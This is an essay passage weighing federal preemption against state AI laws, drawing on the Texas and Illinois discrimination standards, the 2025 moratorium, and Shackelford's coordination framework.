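The case for a single national rule is strongest for the training of large models. Developers do not train a separate version for each state, as Lawfare points out, so a state that regulates training changes the product for the whole country, including for voters who had no say in the rule. Thierer, in testimony for the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, counted almost 50 AI bills pending in California and more than 130 in New York, and argued that those two states should not dictate national policy.

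Differing definitions also cost companies money. Texas forbids building or using AI with the intent to discriminate, and discriminatory results alone do not prove intent, while in Illinois such results can be enough to break the law. A seller can satisfy both states by meeting the Illinois standard everywhere, but it has to pay a lawyer to work this out, and pay again whenever another state passes a law. A large company spreads the expense over many customers, but for a firm with ten employees it may be a reason to stay out of the market.

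Defenders of state laws can fairly reply that counting bills exaggerates the problem, since most never pass. Many that do pass impose no duties on companies. For example, the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* notes that Wyoming, Iowa and Florida each approved at least $2.5 million for AI education. California's revenue threshold exempts small developers from the heaviest duties. It is also not unusual for one state's rules to affect other states. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork Californians eat.

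Another reply is that the 2025 moratorium offered almost nothing to replace the state laws. When Congress has overridden states, it has typically supplied a federal rule on the same subject, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The Supreme Court has also held that Congress may not forbid states to legislate unless it regulates private conduct itself.

The two sides are partly talking about different laws. The argument about training is persuasive for rules that would change how a company builds a model, and a federal standard makes sense for those rules. The argument is weak against the Illinois hiring law, which an employer can follow in Chicago without affecting anyone in Dallas. LawAI proposes dividing authority between the states and the federal government in steps over several years, which would allow for this difference and for mistakes.

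Shackelford has dealt mainly with coordination. He and Dockery complained about uncoordinated regulators, which supports critics of a patchwork of state laws, but his interest in lessons from the states supports its defenders. His co-author Raymond is closer to the critics. She told the Kelley School that rules from many different places keep data in "silos" and that researchers need to share it. His framework has no clear answer to the cost to small firms or to the complaint that California legislates for everyone. A federal minimum that states could exceed would fit his framework well, but small firms' legal bills would stay about the same.
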